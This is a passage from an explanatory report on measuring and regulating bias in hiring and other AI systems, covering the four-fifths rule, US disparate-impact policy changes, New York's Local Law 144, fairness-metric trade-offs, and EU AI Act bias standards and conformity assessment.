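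Treating the ratio as a target creates another legal risk. The quickest way to raise the ratio is to give the disadvantaged group a lower pass mark, but since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race or sex. An optimiser that only targets 0.8 may reach this illegal solution before a legal one. An engineer can instead look for a better predictor of job performance, or drop an input that adds little accuracy and a lot of disparity.

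The calculation is still useful, since a ratio of 0.5 with hundreds of applicants is a good reason to find out what happened. But it is a mistake to stop at the ratio, whether it is above or below 0.8.

### The Guidelines after the federal policy changes

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The EEOC then announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations of disparate-impact complaints, according to a letter to the agency's chair from Scott, a Democratic member of Congress.

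The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026 and concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that holding employers liable for unequal results, without regard to their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions by race, and it used the New Haven firefighters as its main example. In its view, employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the detailed validation duties are unlawful. The Justice Department said employers can use practices such as aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores without fear of liability merely because results differ between groups.

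Under this reading, an impact ratio of 0.5 would rarely lead to liability, though the opinion allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the federal equal employment agencies rejected the opinion, arguing that the Supreme Court had long treated disparate impact as compatible with the ban on intentional discrimination and that the opinion relied on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice had joined. The objection is serious because the *Ricci* majority had already explained how to reconcile the two rules without striking either down. But the opinion also relies on newer decisions, and the current Court may see the matter differently.

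The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. It is not a court ruling and does not change the statute. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws.

In July 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind its version of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for when it takes effect, and notes that such dates often slip. By October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The Guidelines stay in the EEOC's regulations until a final rule takes effect.

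Rescission would not remove the other agencies' copies of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Labor Department's copy was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, although the president had revoked the executive order it cites first as its legal basis. Employers sued by an applicant would still need to prove business necessity, but without the EEOC's description of how to do it. According to National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts would keep using the Guidelines' validation methods.

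A separate EEOC proposal may matter more for the calculation. It would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity, which are needed to calculate an impact ratio.

Other federal agencies have abandoned disparate impact. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases around the same time (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

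The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Maryland parents who say a school district designed its admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the case because these children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the ruling could also affect employment law.

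### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance.

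For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Many tools only give scores. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the overall median, then divides each share by the highest share.

Using the median makes the calculation uniform, but the median may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. The audit would be correct, but women could learn little from it about their chances of an interview.

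Combining sex and race also creates small groups, for which the ratios are unreliable. Under the city's rules, an auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but a tool could treat a small group badly without the published ratios showing it.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law. Discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant may get their first evidence for a lawsuit from the published ratio. Supporters of disclosure could argue that the law is meant to put pressure on employers in this way, without treating one number as the definition of discrimination, but it can only do so if employers publish their ratios.

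Few employers seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell which employers use a tool that the law covers, so a missing audit may mean either a violation or no duty to audit, which the paper calls "null compliance". The city's rules count a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide for itself that the law does not apply.

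The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's public hotline, which failed to route three-quarters of them correctly.

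The city's figure of one cannot show that employers comply, because another public body reviewed the same 32 companies and found 17 cases. Those 17 are only potential violations, however, and the sample is small. Relying on complaints is also a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them, especially if the employer has not sent the notice.

The federal Guidelines treat missing data more strictly. If an employer has kept no data on adverse impact and employs noticeably few people from a group compared with the relevant labour market, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. A similar presumption in New York would give employers a reason to publish even a mediocre ratio.

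### India's fairness rating

India's standard lets the threshold vary from one system to another. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the Department of Telecommunications, published TEC 57050:2023, a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, use it as an example both of a standard and of an assessment procedure, since it covers testing and certification as well. (Agarwal works for the same department.)

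An assessor first examines the risk of bias in the system and its use, then chooses fairness measures and sets thresholds for them, and finally tests the system against the thresholds. A phone company could therefore require smaller differences between groups from software that decides who gets a contract than from software that suggests ringtones, whereas the four-fifths rule would apply the same 80% threshold to both.

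The rating adds a way to compare products. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022), by Avinash Agarwal and colleagues, was published before the standard and proposes a bias index for each protected characteristic and a single fairness score for the whole system. A single score lets buyers compare systems even if they cannot interpret six different measures.

A single score discards information. Suppose a rating averaged the gaps between two groups on three measures. A system with a 10-percentage-point gap on each would score the same as one with no gap on two measures and a 30-point gap on the third. If the third measure is how often the system wrongly refuses someone a contract, the second system may be much worse. If the developer set the thresholds, a good rating also depends partly on how strict the developer chose to make them.

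### Why fairness measures conflict

A system generally cannot do well on every fairness measure at once, so a drafter has to choose among them. Chouldechova (2017) explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

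Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. Four quantities matter for each group:

- The base rate *p* is the share of people who will actually reoffend.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool labels high-risk anyway, out of all those who will not reoffend.

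Chouldechova showed that any three of them fix the fourth:

> FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of size N, the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × p × N reoffenders as high-risk. For each of these, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV) / PPV other people as high-risk. Dividing the number of people wrongly labeled high-risk by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

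Suppose the tool has a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

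Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group B. This can happen even if the developer made no mistake and did not use race as an input. With these base rates, if the two groups have equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, their false positive rates must differ.

The developer can equalise a different pair of measures, but then the remaining one diverges:

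| Equal in both groups | Measure that differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| FNR 20%, FPR 10% | Predictive value | 89% | 67% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | False negative rate | 80% | 20% |

In the second row, one in nine high-risk labels is wrong in group A and one in three in group B. In the third row, the tool misses most reoffenders in group A. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no errors, but neither is common. A standard can allow small differences, which helps when the base rates are close. But with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, tight limits on the differences in all three measures would still exclude every realistic tool.

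The same arithmetic affects the four-fifths rule. Suppose the tool selects job applicants, and the base rate is the share of them who would do the job well. In the first example, it selects 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, so the impact ratio is 0.4. Even a tool that selected exactly the suitable applicants would have the same ratio, because the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates whenever both groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate.

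This could be an argument against the four-fifths rule, but only if the base rates are trustworthy. If managers gave women lower performance ratings for the same work, fewer women would look suitable in the data, and even a tool that fit the data perfectly would repeat the managers' judgement. Unequal selection rates may then be the only visible sign of the problem. Arrest records raise the same doubt in criminal justice, because they show whom the police arrested, not everyone who committed a crime.

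### Choosing a measure or leaving the choice open

Mathematics cannot determine which measure should be equal, because each measure protects different people. A defendant who will not reoffend cares most about the false positive rate. A judge acting on a label wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant. Rejected job applicants may care about selection rates if they distrust how the employer judges suitability.

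The drafter of a standard therefore has to choose a fairness measure or leave the choice to someone else. Requiring one measure makes products comparable and prevents a company from testing ten and publishing the most flattering. It also imposes one view of fairness on every use the standard covers, even though errors do different harm in different uses. A false positive from a medical screening tool may mean an unnecessary second test, while one from COMPAS may contribute to someone staying in jail.

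The EU AI Act makes no such choice. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise it for referring to discriminatory impacts and unfair biases without naming any measure, which they think creates a liability risk for companies. They propose a public dashboard that would show several measures and let users choose the one that suits the application. (EU discrimination law itself has generally avoided fixed thresholds.)

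The proposal also shows why a standard needs exact definitions. Teodorescu and colleagues define "equalized odds" as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. Each group's two rates add up to 1, so equalizing one equalizes the other. The usual definition requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. An engineer who followed the dashboard's definition could give the COMPAS-like tool in the first example a perfect score, because that definition ignores the false positive rates of 20% and 5%.

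A standard that lets the company choose the fairness measure and threshold can still limit how it chooses them. The standard could require the company to name both before testing, explain whom each kind of error harms, and publish the other measures alongside the chosen one. Standards for managing bias mostly use requirements like these.

An employer also has no direct way to measure its hiring software's false negative rate, the share of suitable applicants who were turned away, because it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. It can estimate the software's predictive value from the performance of the people it hired. A regulator that wants a figure from every employer can ask for selection rates, which require only a list of applicants, their groups and the decisions.

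## Fairness as a managed process

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for bias in its data and address any it finds, but does not name a fairness measure. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 for software that ranks job applicants. Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that the Act leaves many difficult normative questions to organisations with mainly technical expertise.

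Standards bodies have mostly responded with procedures for finding and treating bias, and have left the main choices to the company. In its first standardisation request, in 2023, the Commission had called for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases". It also mentioned proxy discrimination, in which a neutral detail such as a postcode stands in for ethnic origin.

### The duty to examine data

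Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, tune and test a system. Paragraph 2(f) requires the provider to examine these data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. This requirement applies especially to feedback, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if an employer hires only people the software ranked highly, and the provider retrains the software on those people's careers, the retraining can reinforce an early mistake.

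Paragraph 2(g) then requires "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess, and suit the place and setting where the employer will use it. For example, applications from Stockholm may be a poor basis for ranking applicants in Lisbon.

The article requires the provider to mitigate bias but not to eliminate it. It also covers only data, and engineers can build an unfair system from a representative dataset, for example by training it to predict the wrong thing. If a system does not learn from data, only its test data must meet the requirements, according to the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

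### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company cannot compare how its software treats two ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each. Ignoring this information does not make the software fair, because other data can reveal it. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of hiring models in which applicants' schools and extracurricular activities indirectly reintroduced their gender.

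Danesi and colleagues go further and recommend starting with all the variables, including sensitive ones. Their argument is mathematical, and they do not test it on real applicants. Their approach is also legally risky in hiring, since a model that scores people partly by sex treats them differently because of their sex. A company can avoid this problem by using the sensitive data only to test the rankings.

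The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can test for sex bias under the ordinary privacy rules. It needs an exception to test for bias related to ethnic origin or disability. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally contained such an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to other companies and public bodies.

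Under Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
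- Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Some of these conditions make bias harder to check. Read strictly, the ban on access by other parties prevents a provider from giving the data to an independent tester. Deleting the data protects applicants, but an assessor may then be unable to repeat the original test, and the provider needs new data to find out whether the bias has returned.

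The extension covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, and deployers of high-risk systems. It matters to employers because they, rather than the software company, usually hold the applicants' data. An employer could now ask applicants about their ethnic origin and calculate selection rates, but under the same strict reading it could share only the totals with the provider, not the individual answers. Article 4a permits these additional organisations to look for bias but does not require it.

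The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justify the extension with the example of software that scores permit and licence applications and can keep some groups from public services. They also explain that the permission takes effect before the high-risk rules so that providers can prepare.

The Commission had proposed a weaker test, which required only that the processing be "necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that both the Council and the Parliament insisted on strict necessity. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had listed the wider use of sensitive data among their main concerns, according to a summary on Mondaq. Their worry is reasonable, because a database of applicants' religions and disabilities could itself be used to discriminate if it were leaked or misused.

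### Three documents on managing bias

ISO and IEC standards define bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, traces the word to the game of bowls, where it described a ball deliberately weighted on one side so that it curves. Hiring software is likewise meant to treat qualified and unqualified applicants differently, so the standards use the word "unwanted" for differences it should not produce.

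ISO/IEC TS 12791 is a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number. The European edition is CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791* (2024). According to the abstract in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, its techniques "can be applied throughout the AI system life cycle". The word "can" means they are optional. Davis and Schmidt find that the document avoids the contested questions of what bias is and how best to mitigate it.

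The IEEE 7003-2024 standard centres on a "bias profile", a record that the developer keeps throughout the system's life. The profile sets out who could affect or be affected by the system, how well the data represent them, what risks the developer found and the reasons for the developer's decisions. The developer also watches for drift, which occurs when the applicants or the labour market change after training.

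The draft European standard, prEN 18283, is the only one of the three intended to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from design choices, so its scope is broader than Article 10's.

| | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | IEEE 7003-2024 | prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Treat unwanted bias at each stage of the system's life | Keep a bias profile and monitor for drift | Assess and treat bias in data, models and design |
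| Left to the developer | Which techniques to use and how much bias to accept | Which differences are justified | The specification that helps determine which bias is unwanted |
| Evidence | Test results against the developer's own criteria | The profile and the reasons in it | Objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable", under the Commission's request |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | No presumption | No presumption | Presumption for the parts of the law it covers, if the Commission cites it |

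The committee's experts reviewed prEN 18283 in depth at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. They aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026 for sale. National bodies normally publish a European draft this way when they invite comments on it. By early December, no comments on this draft and no reply from the drafters had become public.

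The quality management standard gives an idea of how long the rest may take. ETUC reports that the standard's public enquiry drew 1,288 comments and that the draft failed to get enough votes. The Commission cited the revised standard almost a year after the enquiry opened. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard in October or November 2027, only weeks before providers of hiring software have to comply.

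### One hiring system, two teams

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It trained the software on past applications and on managers' ratings of the people hired. Two competent teams now examine it for bias. Both identify the affected groups, look for sources of bias, choose and justify a measure, test, treat any problem, document the work and monitor the product. They could still disagree at each of these points:

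| Decision | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups to examine | Sex, age, ethnic origin and disability, plus combinations such as women over 50 | Sex and age |
| Whether sensitive data are strictly necessary | Yes, so it asks volunteers for them | No, because the software does not use them |
| Whether the managers' ratings are a fair measure of performance | No | Yes |
| Which fairness measure to use | The share of each group shortlisted | The share of good performers in each group shortlisted |
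| What limit to set | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 | A gap of at most five percentage points |
| Whom to include in the test | All past applicants | Only those hired, because the others have no ratings |
| Whether to treat the software | Yes, by removing an input | No |
| What to record about rejected options | Every measure it tried | The chosen measure and the reason for it |
| When to test again | Every three months | After each update |

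CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias, helps teams look for its sources by distinguishing human cognitive bias, bias in data and bias that engineers introduce through their decisions. In this example, a manager may underrate women, past hiring may have left few older people in the data, and an engineer may have chosen to predict ratings when the employer cares about the quality of the work. The report can prompt a team to ask about the ratings, but Teams A and B can reach different answers from the same ratings.

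These disagreements can change whether the software is judged fair. Suppose it ranks 1,000 past applicants and shortlists 280 of them: 192 of the 600 men (32%) and 88 of the 400 women (22%). Team A calculates an impact ratio of 0.69, which is below its minimum. The team traces much of the difference to an input that penalises breaks in employment, which are more common among the women. Without that input, the software shortlists 174 men (29%) and 106 women (26.5%), and the ratio rises to 0.91.

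Team B looks at the 200 people who were hired and received good ratings. The software shortlists 90 of the 150 men (60%) and 29 of the 50 women (58%). The gap of two percentage points is within the team's limit, so Team B does not change the software.

Team B's data include too few women to check a five-point limit. With only 50, chance alone could shift the measured gap by more than ten points. The test also leaves out good applicants whom the employer never hired. Team A's change has a drawback too, because if breaks in employment help to predict performance, removing them will make some of the employer's choices worse.

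An assessor who checks only the procedure could pass both teams. One fairness test in the mapping of the AI Act by Buscemi and colleagues is whether the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups, which both teams did for men and women. Another test, for gaps in representation, might reveal that Team B had examined too few women or had ignored disabled applicants. Neither test determines how large a difference is acceptable. According to the British Standards Institution, the draft standard on risk management likewise requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying a level.

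A bias standard could require each team to name its measure and limit in advance and to test enough people from each group to detect a difference as large as the limit. If it also required teams to report selection rates, Team B would have to explain the 32% and 22% rates in its report.

### Bias that the developer does not regard as unwanted

The published scope of prEN 18283 includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The wording appears on DIN's page and in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI*. This wording is a problem if a company's specification calls for the thing that causes a disparity.

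Suppose Team B specifies that the software should prefer applicants with continuous employment, because the employer wants people who will stay. The software follows this specification and shortlists fewer women as a result. On a narrow reading of the scope, this disparity does not count as unwanted, so the standard does not require the company to treat it. If "and" means that both companies must object to a bias, the standard would also exclude a bias that the provider wants to remove but the employer accepts.

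The scope allows a broader reading because it "includes" unwanted bias, which leaves room for other kinds, and adds "in the context of the AI Act". A provider that follows the quality management standard also has to turn its legal duties into system requirements, so its specification should already rule out unlawful discrimination. ETUC's February newsletter summarises the draft more narrowly, as addressing bias "not intended by the AI provider or AI deployer", without the word "includes". The newsletter is unofficial, but it shows how easily a reader can take the narrow meaning from the text.

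Even the broader reading leaves a problem, because indirect discrimination is unlawful only if the employer cannot justify it. Team B may believe that a preference for continuous employment is justified, write it into the specification and record no unwanted bias. The company has then answered the legal question itself at the start of the process, perhaps without consulting a lawyer.

Article 10 of the AI Act refers to biases "likely to" lead to prohibited discrimination, whether or not the developer wants them. If the standard defined bias more narrowly, the Commission could restrict its citation, as it did with EN 18031-2 over its password rule.

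Good intentions are no defence to indirect discrimination in an employment case either. The employer has to show that the preference serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) points out that EU equality law reverses the burden of proof once there is a prima facie case, so a rejected applicant with evidence of the 32% and 22% figures could make the employer explain them. The employer may then discover that the software company made the crucial choice in a specification the employer never read.

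*Designing for Ethical AI* also states that deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, which could reveal such a choice. But Article 27 of the AI Act imposes this duty mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit scoring and certain insurance systems. Most private employers do not have to do so.

The drafters could close the gap by using likely effect to define which bias must be examined, as Article 10 does, and keeping "unwanted" for the later step of deciding what to treat. The provider would then have to report the disparity even if it chose not to correct it, and explain that choice. Anyone commenting on the draft should check the definition of unwanted bias and the annex entries for Article 10(2)(f) and (g), since the requirements may be stricter than the scope suggests.

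### Whether bias procedures change outcomes

There is very little direct evidence. No published study appears to compare products developed under TS 12791 or IEEE 7003 with similar products developed without them, and no such study is possible yet for prEN 18283. But research on individual steps gives some reasons for optimism.

The closest experiment is *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. About 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness of bias and technical knowledge. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, which supports Article 10's focus on data. Better data also led engineers to work harder and respond more to incentives, which accounted for about a third of its benefit. The experiment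 did not test a complete management process, and an engineer on a short assignment faces different pressures from a company with a product to sell.

Correcting the source of a bias can greatly reduce it. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted future medical costs, and because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, it underestimated Black patients' needs. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, their measure of bias fell by 84%. That figure describes the software's predictions, and the study did not follow patients to see whether their care improved. The discovery came from outside researchers with access to the data, not from the company's own procedures.

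Publicity may matter as much as procedure in making products fairer. An audit published in 2018 found that face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women in 21% to 35% of cases. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the companies' newer versions and found error rates of 2% to 17%. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31% and 23%. The companies were not chosen at random, so the comparison cannot prove that the audit caused the improvement. But the three companies knew that outsiders had measured their products and published the results, whereas a company can keep a bias profile private.

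New York's audit law might have provided better evidence on hiring, but employers published too few audits. Researchers could learn more by adapting the speed limit experiment. They would give the same applications to dozens of teams, ask half to follow a bias standard, and compare the resulting shortlists. They would need to measure the applicants' ability independently, because managers' ratings could contain the bias the teams were trying to find.

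## Whether following a standard settles a case

Technical standards are meant to save work by settling a question once for every product. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, set out the conditions under which this is worthwhile. (His title uses "standards" for open-ended legal tests.)

### When it pays to fix the answer in advance

Kaplow distinguishes laws by when someone gives them content. With a speed limit, legislators do the work before anyone drives. With a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, each driver has to guess what a court would accept, and the court works out the answer after an accident. Fixing the content in advance costs more at the start and makes each later decision cheaper, so it suits questions that come up often. In symbols, it pays if

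> F < N × (s − e)

where F is the extra cost of drafting, N is the number of decisions, s is the saving per decision, and e is the average cost per decision of the extra errors that occur because a text written in advance fits some cases badly.

Suppose a detailed rule on bias testing costs €5 million to draft and saves €20,000 each time someone has to judge a product. If applying the rule never led to errors, it would break even at 250 decisions. If one product in 100 were wrongly passed under the rule, and each of these did €500,000 of harm, the harm would average €5,000 per decision. The net saving would fall to €15,000, and the rule would break even at 334 decisions. At one wrongly passed product in 25, the harm would cancel the entire saving, and the rule would never recover its drafting cost.

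Even 334 decisions may be a modest number for the EU. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, cite an assumption that 10% to 20% of the EU's AI companies develop and sell high-risk systems. If each needed one decision, a market of about 1,700 to 3,300 AI companies would be enough to reach 334.

A committee can reduce the errors by writing separate provisions for areas such as hiring and lending, but drafting them takes more work. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate choice from when the law's content is set. A rule fixed in advance can be crude or detailed, and so can a judge's reasoning afterwards.

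The comparison also depends on what would happen without the standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) discusses precedent, which gradually gives an open-ended test fixed content. Once a court has decided what the test means for one employer, others can follow the ruling. A standard therefore saves people only the decisions they would have made before a court settled the point. That can still be a lot of decisions, because a ruling can take years. The EU's highest court ruled on the coded comments about Banco Popular eight years after the bank failed. But a standard for AI may need a new edition every few years, and each edition has to save enough decisions to justify the work of drafting it.

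### Who checks an AI system

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, it has to pass a conformity assessment. The rules are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the official page for that article of the AI Act, and in the 2026 amendment. They create three routes:

| System | Who checks it | What applying harmonised standards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other sensitive uses | The provider | Nothing about the route |
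| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider or a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor) | The provider may check the system itself only if it has applied them, or common specifications |
| AI in products that certain other EU laws regulate, such as toys and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | If the product law lets manufacturers who apply standards skip the outside check, they must also apply standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements |

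A company that sells hiring software checks its own product whether or not it follows a standard. It reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the software conforms. Following a standard becomes useful later, if an authority questions the declaration. The Commission can require outside checks instead, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

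Who checks a biometric system depends partly on which standards exist and how fully the provider applied them. The provider must use a notified body if no suitable harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if it applied a standard only in part. If the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority (a public body that polices products on sale) replaces the notified body.

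Following EN 18286, the only standard cited by late October 2026, does not qualify a provider for self-assessment, which depends on standards for the system itself. Unless the Commission cites other standards or adopts common specifications before December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will have to pay for an outside assessment.

The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, also clarifies that manufacturers do not need an outside assessor merely because their product contains a high-risk AI system. For some other systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment. The Office delegates the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it.

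A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in advance in its documentation do not count as substantial. This avoids a new assessment after every such change, but it also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as an assessor will allow.

### How an authority can challenge the product

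Bisconti and Galisai point out that the presumption of conformity does not remove the duty to comply. They also warn that a vague table linking a standard's clauses to the law's articles weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

Suppose a provider follows every relevant standard, and an authority then receives complaints that its hiring software rejects far more women than men. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights must evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements. The provider cannot stop the evaluation by pointing to the standards. What happens next depends on what the authority finds:

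| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The provider did not follow the standard properly | It loses the presumption and has to prove conformity in another way |
| The standard does not cover the requirement at issue | The provider never had a presumption on that point |
| The provider followed the standard, but the system still breaks the Act | The authority orders a correction; if it later has to restrict the system, it reports the shortcoming in the standard |
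| The system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | The authority can order measures anyway |

If the system breaks the Act, the authority can give the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the provider does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months. A report that the standard was at fault could lead the Commission to restrict the standard's citation, so one product's failure may limit how far every other provider can rely on that standard.

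The last row of the table comes from the European Commission's *Article 82*, which covers systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The Commission reviews the national measure and decides whether it is justified. No committee can foresee every way software might harm people, so without the power to act against compliant systems, an authority would have to leave a dangerous one on sale until someone revised the rules. A provider could still reasonably complain that it did everything the law required and has to change its product anyway.

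### Claims under other laws

A rejected applicant would usually sue the employer under discrimination law. The presumption of conformity does not apply there because it concerns the software company's duties under the AI Act, so the employer still has to justify a practice that disadvantages women. The software company's bias tests might help the employer show that it chose the software carefully, or help the applicant show that the employer could have known about the disparity.

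The AI Act does not change the GDPR, except through the Act's provisions on using sensitive data to correct bias and on reusing personal data in supervised test environments. A provider could therefore meet a data-quality standard with a balanced, accurate and well-documented set of CVs that it had no legal basis to collect under the GDPR.

Courts can be reluctant to let any single document settle whether security was "appropriate" under Article 32 of the GDPR. Hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and some of those people sought compensation. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the breach did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate. The agency had to prove that they were appropriate, and the national court had to examine the actual measures and risks. The Court also held that an expert's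 report is not automatically necessary or sufficient proof. A judge would presumably treat a certificate for a security standard the same way, as useful evidence that still has to be compared with the risks.

### Certification under the GDPR

Under Article 42 of the GDPR, a company can have a processing operation certified, such as an online pharmacy's handling of prescriptions. An accredited certification body or a data protection authority issues the certificate, which lasts for up to three years. Under the article, certification does not reduce the company's responsibility for complying with the law.

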